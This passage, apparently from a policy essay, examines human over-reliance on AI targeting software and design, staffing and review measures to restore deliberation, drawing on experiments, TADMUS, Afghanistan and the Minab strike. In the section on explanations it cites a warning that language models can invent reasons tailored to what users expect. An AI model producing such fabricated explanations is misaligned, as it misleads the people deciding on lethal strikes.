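If forcing reduces accuracy when the software is right, it makes sense to reserve it for cases where the software is likely to be wrong. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, tested this idea by varying how long people had to decide. In their first experiment, 47 people predicted whether students would pass a class, with help from an AI that they were told was 85 percent accurate. In a few cases, the researchers secretly reversed a correct AI prediction. Participants rejected 48 percent of these planted errors when they had 10 seconds, and 67 percent when they had 25. They rejected about 10 percent of the other predictions under either time limit, so the extra time does not seem to have made them more suspicious of the AI in general. The experiment was small, and the true increase in planted errors rejected with 15 more seconds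 could be anywhere from 1.5 to 27 percentage points.

Rastogi and colleagues then worked out how to divide a fixed amount of time. They assumed that more time helps when the AI is unsure and does not help when it is confident. The best plan is then to give every confident case the minimum and share out the rest:

time per doubtful case = (average time − share of confident cases × minimum time) / share of doubtful cases

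With twenty reviewers and 5,000 targets a day, each target gets an average of 5.76 person-minutes of review. If the software marks a tenth of the targets as doubtful and reviewers spend three minutes on each of the others, they can spend (5.76 − 0.9 × 3) / 0.1, or about 31 minutes, on each doubtful one.

In a test with 479 people, the plan did not improve overall accuracy, which stayed between 61 and 62 percent in every group, including the one without AI. It did help in the cases it was meant for, where the AI was unsure and wrong. In those cases, participants who had more time and knew that the AI was unsure were right 43.8 percent of the time, compared with 36 to 38 percent in the other groups with AI and 61.8 percent in the group without it. Those who got more time without being told why did no better than the rest, and began to distrust the AI even when it was confident. The experiment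 can't show how much of the benefit came from the time and how much from the label.

In targeting, the bigger difficulty is that software can assign high confidence to a wrong answer, for example when it identifies a naval building from an old picture. At Minab, a rule based on the model's confidence might have put the school among the three-minute files. A headquarters could instead sort files by the age of the images, the number of independent sources and the harm a mistake would do. This seems sensible, but Rastogi and colleagues did not test it.

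### Slower answers

Another idea is to delay the machine's answer. *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy* (Park, Barber and colleagues, 2019) reports that a delay can help people judge how good an algorithm is. In a thesis on simple visual tasks, *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction*, Park (2020) found that people followed good algorithms more and bad ones somewhat less when the answers came more slowly. In interviews, participants said they used the wait to think about their own estimate and compare it with the machine's.

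But people also read meaning into a delay. According to *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic but not human* (2020), people think prediction is easy for a machine, so they don't take a slow answer as a sign of careful work. Neuroscience News' *Faster AI Isn’t Always Perceived as Better* warns that people may instead trust a slower system too much because they assume it has thought harder. Either way, an unrelated timer would influence the officer's judgment of the warehouse. A fake "processing" message would also mislead her about what the machine is doing. If she has to wait, the software could show her the raw drone video.

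### Confidence figures and explanations

Many designers would rather give people more information than make them wait. Buçinca and colleagues also tried this by telling one group how confident the AI was whenever it was unsure. This group did no better than people who saw only the AI's suggestion and its explanation.

The wording of a probability may matter more than the number. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute) compared telling people doing medical tasks how often an AI was right with telling them how often it was wrong. Stressing the errors protected them better from the AI's biases. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) suggests replacing "there is a 90% chance of an uprising" with a statement that unrest followed in 90 percent of past cases with the same indicators. An officer can then ask whether her case resembles those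 cases.

People normally use their experience with a model to correct its stated accuracy. A 2019 experiment summarised by the Inclusive Design Research Centre found that trust in a model depends on both its stated accuracy and the accuracy people observe. Staff who never learn whom a strike killed can judge the model only by its stated accuracy.

Explanations have had mixed results. In the carbohydrate experiment, everyone who had AI advice could also see an explanation, but when the AI was wrong they still did much worse than people with no AI. But *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, from 2025, reports two experiments in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions. Participants looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations, meant to make participants do some of the thinking themselves, helped less than full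 ones.

The difference probably arises because some explanations are easier to check than others. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking took less effort than solving the problem alone. Anyone can check a proposed path by tracing it with a finger. For a target, two dated pictures with a circle around a new wall would be easy to check, but "this building resembles 214 known naval stores" would not. Probasco and colleagues also warn that language models can generate made-up reasons that fit what the user expects, and that such explanations make people more likely to accept bad advice.

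### What the Navy changed after the Vincennes

The Navy's programme was called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes how the programme's researchers began by watching experienced officers handle crowded, ambiguous scenarios in a simulator. The officers made much the same mistakes as the crew of the *Vincennes* had. They mixed up track numbers, misremembered whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and stuck with their first assessment when new information contradicted it.

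The researchers designed new displays. One plotted each aircraft's height against its distance from the ship and replayed its path, so nobody had to remember earlier readings. Each alert showed how old it was instead of the clock time when it occurred. A panel called "basis for assessment" listed the evidence for and against treating an aircraft as a threat, along with the assumptions an officer had to accept. If one assumption was that the aircraft carried a weapon, the captain could send a friendly plane to look.

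Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison's *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* contrasts "status" displays, which show what is known, with "command" displays, which show the user what to do. The Navy team mostly chose status displays because officers wanted to check the data before they fired. A ranked list of targets with suggested weapons is much closer to a command display.

Eight expert teams, each led by a captain and a tactical action officer, ran two scenarios with an early version of the displays and two without. With the displays, they picked out more of the important contacts in the early and middle parts of a scenario. They also took more of the required defensive actions against imminent threats and spent less time asking each other for basic data.

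This is good evidence that better displays help experienced officers under pressure, but weaker evidence that they would keep a crew from shooting down an airliner. Morrison and colleagues do not report how often crews fired at the wrong aircraft, and defending the ship more promptly is the opposite of what the *Vincennes* needed. They also could not test the panels separately. The officers thought the list of evidence for and against would help them avoid shooting at friendly or neutral aircraft, but they mostly used the quicker graphical displays, so a crew in a hurry may well skip the list that would give it reason to slow down.

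### A screen for the warehouse

Suppose the usual screen shows the warehouse with the label "rocket store, 86 percent", an estimate of four civilian deaths, a suggested bomb and a button to approve. A redesigned screen might look like this:

| Element | What the officer sees | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Her own view first | A box to record what she thinks the building is before the label appears | Tested on volunteers, with mixed results |
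| Age of the data | Last image 21 days old; database entry unchanged for 14 months | The Navy tested the age of alerts, but only as part of a package |
| Strongest contrary evidence | Two reports of flour deliveries | The Navy tested a similar panel, but only as part of the package |
| Choices | Strike now, get a new image, or do not strike | Conjecture |

The date matters because the 86 percent describes the building as it was three weeks ago. If there is a 10 percent chance each week that the enemy moves the rockets out, the chance that they are still there is 0.86 × 0.9³, or about 63 percent. Suppose also that flour reports like these are twice as likely if the building holds no rockets, and that the software has not already counted them. The odds that the rockets are there then halve, from about 1.7 to 1 to about 0.84 to 1, or a probability of 46 percent. These inputs are invented, and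 no officer would do this calculation at her desk. But the date and the flour reports would give her good reason to ask for a new picture, which the 86 percent alone did not.

The screen lists the choices because its other elements only help her judge what the machine proposed. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) criticizes cognitive forcing in general for offering no help with options other than the recommendation. On this screen, "do not strike" would have its own entry describing what could be done instead, such as having a drone watch the road in case the crates leave. Choosing it should take no more effort than choosing a strike. If approval takes one click and refusal takes a written justification, a tired officer may approve a strike because it is quicker. None of these experiments tested a screen that lists not striking as an option.

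### Dislike, routine clicks and delay

People tend to dislike software that makes them work. Participants in the carbohydrate experiment found the forcing designs more complex, and those who most liked or trusted their system did worst when the AI was wrong. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), 33 of 54 people most disliked the virtual agent that took 6.5 seconds to answer. An armed force that chooses software by staff preference could end up with the version that lets the most errors through.

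People also stop noticing repeated warnings, although changing how a warning looks slows this down, according to research that Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite. Before the Minab strike, commanders reportedly set aside warnings about old data, so showing the data's age is not enough. If the software flags every entry more than a year old and only one in fifty of those is actually out of date, officers will open 49 accurate files for each one that needs correcting. A warning that a wall has appeared since the last review would be harder to dismiss. The experiments can't show whether any of these measures would still work late in a long night shift, because participants answered a few dozen questions rather than reviewing hundreds of target files.

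Delay can also kill. Probasco and colleagues cite General Colin Powell's rule that a commander needs at least 40 percent of the information to decide, but will often be too late if she waits for more than 70 percent. Nobody can measure those percentages, but the warning about waiting is sound. The aircraft approaching the *Vincennes* came about three miles closer in 30 seconds. If it had been attacking, a forced wait of that length could have killed the crew. The same wait on each of 1,000 buildings would add 25 minutes to each reviewer's work if twenty reviewers split the buildings evenly.

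Designers could therefore let staff switch off the forced steps when acting in self-defence. But staff might then claim self-defence just to skip the questions, as the unit behind the Baghuz strike may have done to avoid the usual review.

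## Changes to orders, staffing and review

A headquarters may hand each officer too many files, or let the people who want a strike decide which checks apply. Even a well-designed screen can't prevent this, but commanders can address both problems by order. For instance, they can cap the number of targets per reviewer or give someone outside the operation the power to stop a strike. Hardly anyone has tested such measures on staffs that use AI. The best field evidence is older and comes from Afghanistan, where foreign troops received orders in 2009 to hold back from some strikes that the law allowed.

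### Tactical patience in Afghanistan

*Civilian Lives and the Fate of Campaigns* (Kolenda, 2016) reports that international forces caused 828 civilian deaths in Afghanistan in 2008, 39 percent of that year's total. Kolenda had led troops there and later advised three commanders of ISAF, the NATO-led force. Orders to avoid such deaths already existed. *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), Larry Lewis's review of the military's experience for Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis, a division of the US Joint Staff, lists a set of rules from 2005, a "tactical directive" from 2007 and a rewrite in 2008. Lewis writes that the early versions did not reduce the worst incidents. Senior officers took the problem more seriously after a disaster at Bala Balouk in May 2009.

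General Stanley McChrystal took command of ISAF in June 2009 and soon issued a new directive restricting air attacks. He warned against "winning tactical victories, but suffering strategic defeats" by killing civilians, according to the U.S. Air Force's account of the order. Commanders could still protect troops in direct combat.

Tactical patience meant holding fire when the situation allowed, for example to watch a house for longer or let the fighters leave. Troops had to learn to do this. Before 2009, Lewis writes, training on civilian casualties often consisted of a military lawyer's briefing on the law and the rules of engagement. Later, troops worked through real incidents and practised waiting. Equipment could also give them more time. A car approaching a checkpoint at 54 kilometres an hour covers 15 metres a second. A soldier who can warn the driver at 150 metres therefore has ten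 seconds to see how the driver reacts, while one who can do so only at 60 metres has four. Lewis found that lasers and flares helped, though units did not always have them.

Kolenda reports that civilian deaths caused by ISAF fell by 69 percent by 2012. If he is counting from 2008, ISAF killed about 257 civilians in 2012. He also reports a fall of 41 percent from 2010 to 2012, which implies about 435 deaths in 2010. More than two-thirds of the reduction would then have come by 2010, while the number of foreign troops was still rising, so troop withdrawals can't explain that part of it. *Recounting the Dead*, an academic analysis of deaths and injuries caused by ISAF, calls the early evidence preliminary but reports that casualties from incidents such as checkpoint shootings halved after new directives.

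The contribution of patience itself is harder to judge, because the directive came with better training, close attention from senior officers and a staff that tracked civilian casualties, all of which may have helped. The order also had a gap, which showed when Colonel Klein falsely declared "troops in contact" at Kunduz about two months after McChrystal issued it.

### Whether restraint cost soldiers' lives

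Critics of the directive feared that soldiers would die because they could not get air support. Lewis concluded from the available data that protecting civilians was a "win-win", with no apparent harm to the mission or increase in friendly casualties. Kolenda reports that deaths in ground fighting, adjusted for the number of troops, were 7 percent lower in 2012 than in 2006, before the first directive. Ground fighting is the relevant measure because troops in a firefight are the most likely to call for an air strike.

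But other factors that affect soldiers' deaths can also change over six years. Suppose restraint raised the death rate in ground fighting by 10 percent, while better equipment and medical care lowered it by 15 percent. The combined rate would be 1.10 × 0.85, or 0.935 of the original, a fall of 6.5 percent even though restraint had caused more deaths.

The years in between fit Kolenda's argument less well. Troop deaths rose sharply from about 2009, when civilian deaths were falling fastest. He thinks this was most likely because newly arrived US troops were fighting their way into Taliban strongholds such as Helmand and Kandahar. That is plausible, but national totals can't show whether the rise came from this fighting or from restraint.

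Later events support him better. In August 2010, General David Petraeus, who had succeeded McChrystal, removed restrictions that some commanders had added to the directive. He also tightened the central rule by requiring troops to establish that no civilians were present before using air strikes or artillery, except in self-defence. *Tactical Directive Stresses Coalition, Afghan Partnership* (Garamone, 2010) reported that all patrols now had to include Afghan forces, who would notice local details that foreigners missed. Over the next two years, US deaths per deployed soldier in ground fighting fell by 22 percent, and civilian deaths also fell. But Petraeus had loosened some restrictions while tightening others, and by 2012 US troops were leaving.

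A better test would compare similar firefights in the same district and month, some where troops got the air support they asked for and some where they did not. Neither Lewis nor Kolenda reports such a comparison. Kolenda also helped recommend the reforms he was judging, and Lewis says reliable military counts of civilian casualties began only in 2009. The evidence makes large and lasting harm to soldiers unlikely, but it does not rule out some harm.

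For a headquarters working through a list of buildings, this problem mostly disappears, because no soldiers are outside waiting for help. The headquarters may also have less reason for restraint. ISAF needed the support of Afghan villagers, and even there, The Dupuy Institute's *So What Does My Book Say About Afghanistan?* (2021) found it easier to see that the tighter rules were saving civilians than to tell how much they helped to win the war. A commander bombing a country from a distance may see no military benefit in patience.

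### The 2022 plan and its staff

Lewis complained in 2013 that forces were relearning the same lessons in each campaign. What troops learned at Iraqi checkpoints did not seem to reach Afghanistan, and what they learned about air strikes in Afghanistan did not reach the NATO forces that bombed Libya. In August 2022, the Pentagon adopted a Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, with 133 actions under 11 objectives, to make such lessons permanent. It called for training more staff, building a shared database of civilian harm and improving checks against mistaken identification. According to ProPublica, the plan was meant to embed civilian-harm specialists in targeting teams.

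The Department of War Inspector General (2026) found that the Pentagon had mostly completed more than half of the objectives by February 2025, but had not fully met any by the deadline that September. Slow hiring and vague instructions had caused delays from the start. In February 2025, two senior officials proposed eliminating or heavily cutting the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Hegseth had still not announced a decision in April 2026, but much of the department had acted as if he had. The Army stopped paying for the database and for red-team instructors, and many specialists left or moved to other jobs.

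The center shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). Central Command's own team went from ten to one. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told the inspector general that the department still complied with the law requiring a center because it had full-time staff. Representative Adam Smith disagreed, telling the Army's leader, "You are in violation of the law right now on civilian harm," according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*.

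Just Security notes concerns about the office's political independence because of the new inspector general's actions and earlier ties to the Trump administration. If the office favored the administration, the situation is probably worse than its report describes. Wes Bryant, the center's former head of harm assessments, called the report a "whitewash".

Nobody can say how many lives the plan saved while it was working. In 2024, Congress's audit office recommended that the Pentagon set goals and measure the plan's effects, but the Pentagon refused. The 2025 bombing of Yemen doesn't show how many lives the plan saved either, because the programme was already collapsing. The United States later accepted that it had killed 80 civilians at a port and 68 at a detention centre, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). Most of the dead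 at the port worked there. A specialist could have predicted that workers would be present, but someone would have had to act on that prediction to save them.

While cutting specialists, the Pentagon was developing software to do some of their work. In an Army exercise, an AI assistant cut the time needed to assess the civilians in an area by 97 percent. If an assessment used to take one person an hour, it would now take 1.8 minutes. One person could then produce about 33 an hour, more than three times the previous output of a team of ten, but would have less than two minutes to catch an error such as a missed school. The Intercept's account gives no accuracy figure for the assistant, though one defence official told the site that a related tool in Maven gave civilians a "better layer of protection".

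### Caps, red teams and the power to stop a strike

A cap on targets per reviewer would most directly protect review time. CSIS describes the 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war as ten times what was possible before Maven. If the number of reviewers stayed the same, each target got a tenth of the attention. With a cap, a commander who wanted 1,000 strikes would have to find more reviewers or start the reviews earlier. She could still evade the cap, for example by counting a compound of twelve buildings as one target or by assigning clerks to the review.

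A flat cap also allows as much time for a tank in the desert as for the warehouse on the edge of town. It makes more sense to spend longer on strikes where a mistake would kill more people, and US forces already refer strikes with high expected civilian harm to more senior officials. However, the estimate of harm depends on the file being right. Suppose a file describes a building as a naval office and predicts no civilian deaths, but there is a 1 percent chance that the building is now a school with 150 people inside. If a strike on the school would kill them all, the expected toll is 1.5 deaths. A rule based on the file's estimate would give that building the shortest review. A better rule would base review time on how many people would die if the file were wrong and how long ago anyone checked it.

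The usual remedy for a staff that has convinced itself is a red team, a group outside the planning staff that argues for other explanations of the same evidence. In Kabul, a red team might have asked whether the man in the white Corolla was carrying water. The 2022 plan called for red teams in targeting, and the Army restarted its red-team school with a six-week course in 2023, before funding ran out. The Joint Staff has since looked into training at the University at Albany. The inspector general's report describes courses and policies but gives no figures for how many mistakes the teams caught. A red team that reads only the planners' file will share the file's errors, so it needs its own sources and enough time to consult them.

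Even a good objection may not change a decision, because in the American system lawyers and specialists advise and the commander decides. Bryant told The Intercept that the center had little or no influence on operations. Another official doubted that full staffing would have helped, saying Hegseth's subordinates would have sidelined the center anyway. Hegseth has also fired the military's top lawyers, The Intercept (2026) reported in August, and the firings could make other lawyers more reluctant to object.

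An absolute veto would create the opposite problem, because a specialist who is blamed for civilian deaths but never for a missed launcher will stop too many strikes. One compromise would let her pause a strike until a more senior commander outside the operation had read her objection and answered it in writing. The coalition "red card", which lets an ally refuse to take part, is a partial precedent. Nobody seems to have tested a pause like this in a targeting cell, and it would be too slow to use against an incoming missile.

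A shared standard for how certain a commander must be of a target's identity would also help. The inspector general found that the Joint Staff had not defined the level of certainty that officers need to identify a target. The Joint Staff replied that the 2022 plan had asked it only to standardise vocabulary. Without a shared standard, one headquarters might strike at 90 percent certainty and another at 70. If both judge their certainty accurately, 1,000 strikes by each at those levels would include about 100 mistakes by the first and 300 by the second. Both could still report that they had positively identified every target.

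### What Central Command changed after Minab

After the strike on the school, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven, according to a September 2026 Bloomberg report cited in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies, and help analysts work out whether a building has a military or civilian use. Staff also use more public information about civilian activity near a target, and commanders have strengthened procedures for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before they authorise a strike.

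Fresh evidence is probably the most valuable of these. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, a fair amount of public information showed a school at the site. But reviewers who had only outdated material and did not compare new satellite images with old ones had little reason to doubt the target.

Whether added AI checks restore deliberation depends on what staff do with the files the software does not flag. Suppose 10 of 1,000 target files are out of date, and reviewers working alone catch half of them, so five get through. Suppose software then flags eight of the ten, along with 5 percent of the accurate files, for a total of about 58. Twenty reviewers could split the flagged files, spend half an hour on each, and finish in about an hour and a half. If they resolve every flag correctly and still check the other files as before, one outdated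 file gets through, or two if they stop checking the other files. Both results are better than the five missed without the software.

But if the software relies on the same old records as everyone else, it might flag only four of the ten mistakes. Reviewers who stopped checking the files it didn't flag would then let six mistakes through, one more than before they had the software, and would feel safer because a machine had checked every file. Reviewers can therefore come to trust an AI check in place of their own, and its value depends on whether it uses evidence that the original recommendation did not.

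Two older problems may also remain. Maven cannot correct the military's official databases, so an analyst who spots an error in Maven still has to get it fixed there, or the next planner may find the same error. An analyst's note about Minab went astray similarly in 2019. New flags will also make little difference if commanders can set them aside, as they reportedly did with earlier warnings before the school strike. An order could require staff to drop a flagged target from the day's list until someone has resolved the flag. In the example with 58 flags, the commander could still strike 942 targets on the first day.

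None of the reported changes gives the officer who approves a target more time or prompts her to consider whether the strike is worth the harm it will do. At a hearing that September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Pentagon's investigation remains secret, so the public also can't judge whether the changes address the causes of the strike.

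### When the enemy will not wait

Each of these measures takes time or people. During a delay, the enemy may fire a launcher, or a militant leader may leave a house and plan another attack. An enemy who learns that a force hesitates to bomb homes also has a reason to fight from them. Lewis notes that Iraqi forces used human shields and placed equipment in protected sites in 2003. The Afghan figures don't show that restraint made such tactics worse, but they probably wouldn't show it even if it had.

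These objections are decisive for some decisions and weak for others.

| Decision | Main risk of waiting | When people can deliberate |
|---|---|---|
| Shooting down an incoming missile | The people it is aimed at die | Almost entirely beforehand |
| Hitting a launcher that is about to fire | The same | Mostly beforehand, with a last look for civilians nearby |
| Bombing a house from which fighters are shooting at troops | Soldiers die | Partly beforehand; troops may be able to pull back |
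| Bombing a leader found in a house | He gets away | Often on the spot, for minutes or hours |
| Bombing a building on a prepared list | Usually a short delay | Before approval, and again before launch |

The objection is right for missile defence. Nobody can convene a red team in a minute, so commanders have to make the moral choices earlier, by setting rules for when a crew may fire and at what. Better preparation would have helped the Patriot crew in 2003 more than permission to think longer. But rules set in advance still depend on the judgement of the people who set them. Israel's order of 7 October 2023 also settled a moral question beforehand, by allowing officers to risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike on one junior fighter.

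The leader in the house is the hardest case. He may not appear again for months, but striking him usually means attacking a place where people live, using intelligence that staff have had little time to check. Lewis writes that an independent assessment found planned attacks in the 2003 invasion of Iraq relatively good at avoiding civilian casualties, and that the main concerns were about urgent strikes on leaders in cities. A commander could reasonably demand more certainty for such a strike than for one on a launcher, because a leader's escape seldom puts anyone in danger within the hour.

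The objection mostly fails for buildings, which stay where they are, so a day's delay rarely matters unless someone is about to remove what is inside. Supporters of speed can reply that a massive first strike might end a war sooner and save lives overall, but the Iran war is poor evidence for that. O'Connor reported in November 2026 that Iran was still attacking American forces in the region nine months after US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in a day. Steven Feldstein told him that the targeting systems mainly generate as many potential high-value targets as possible and do not assess whether more strikes bring victory.
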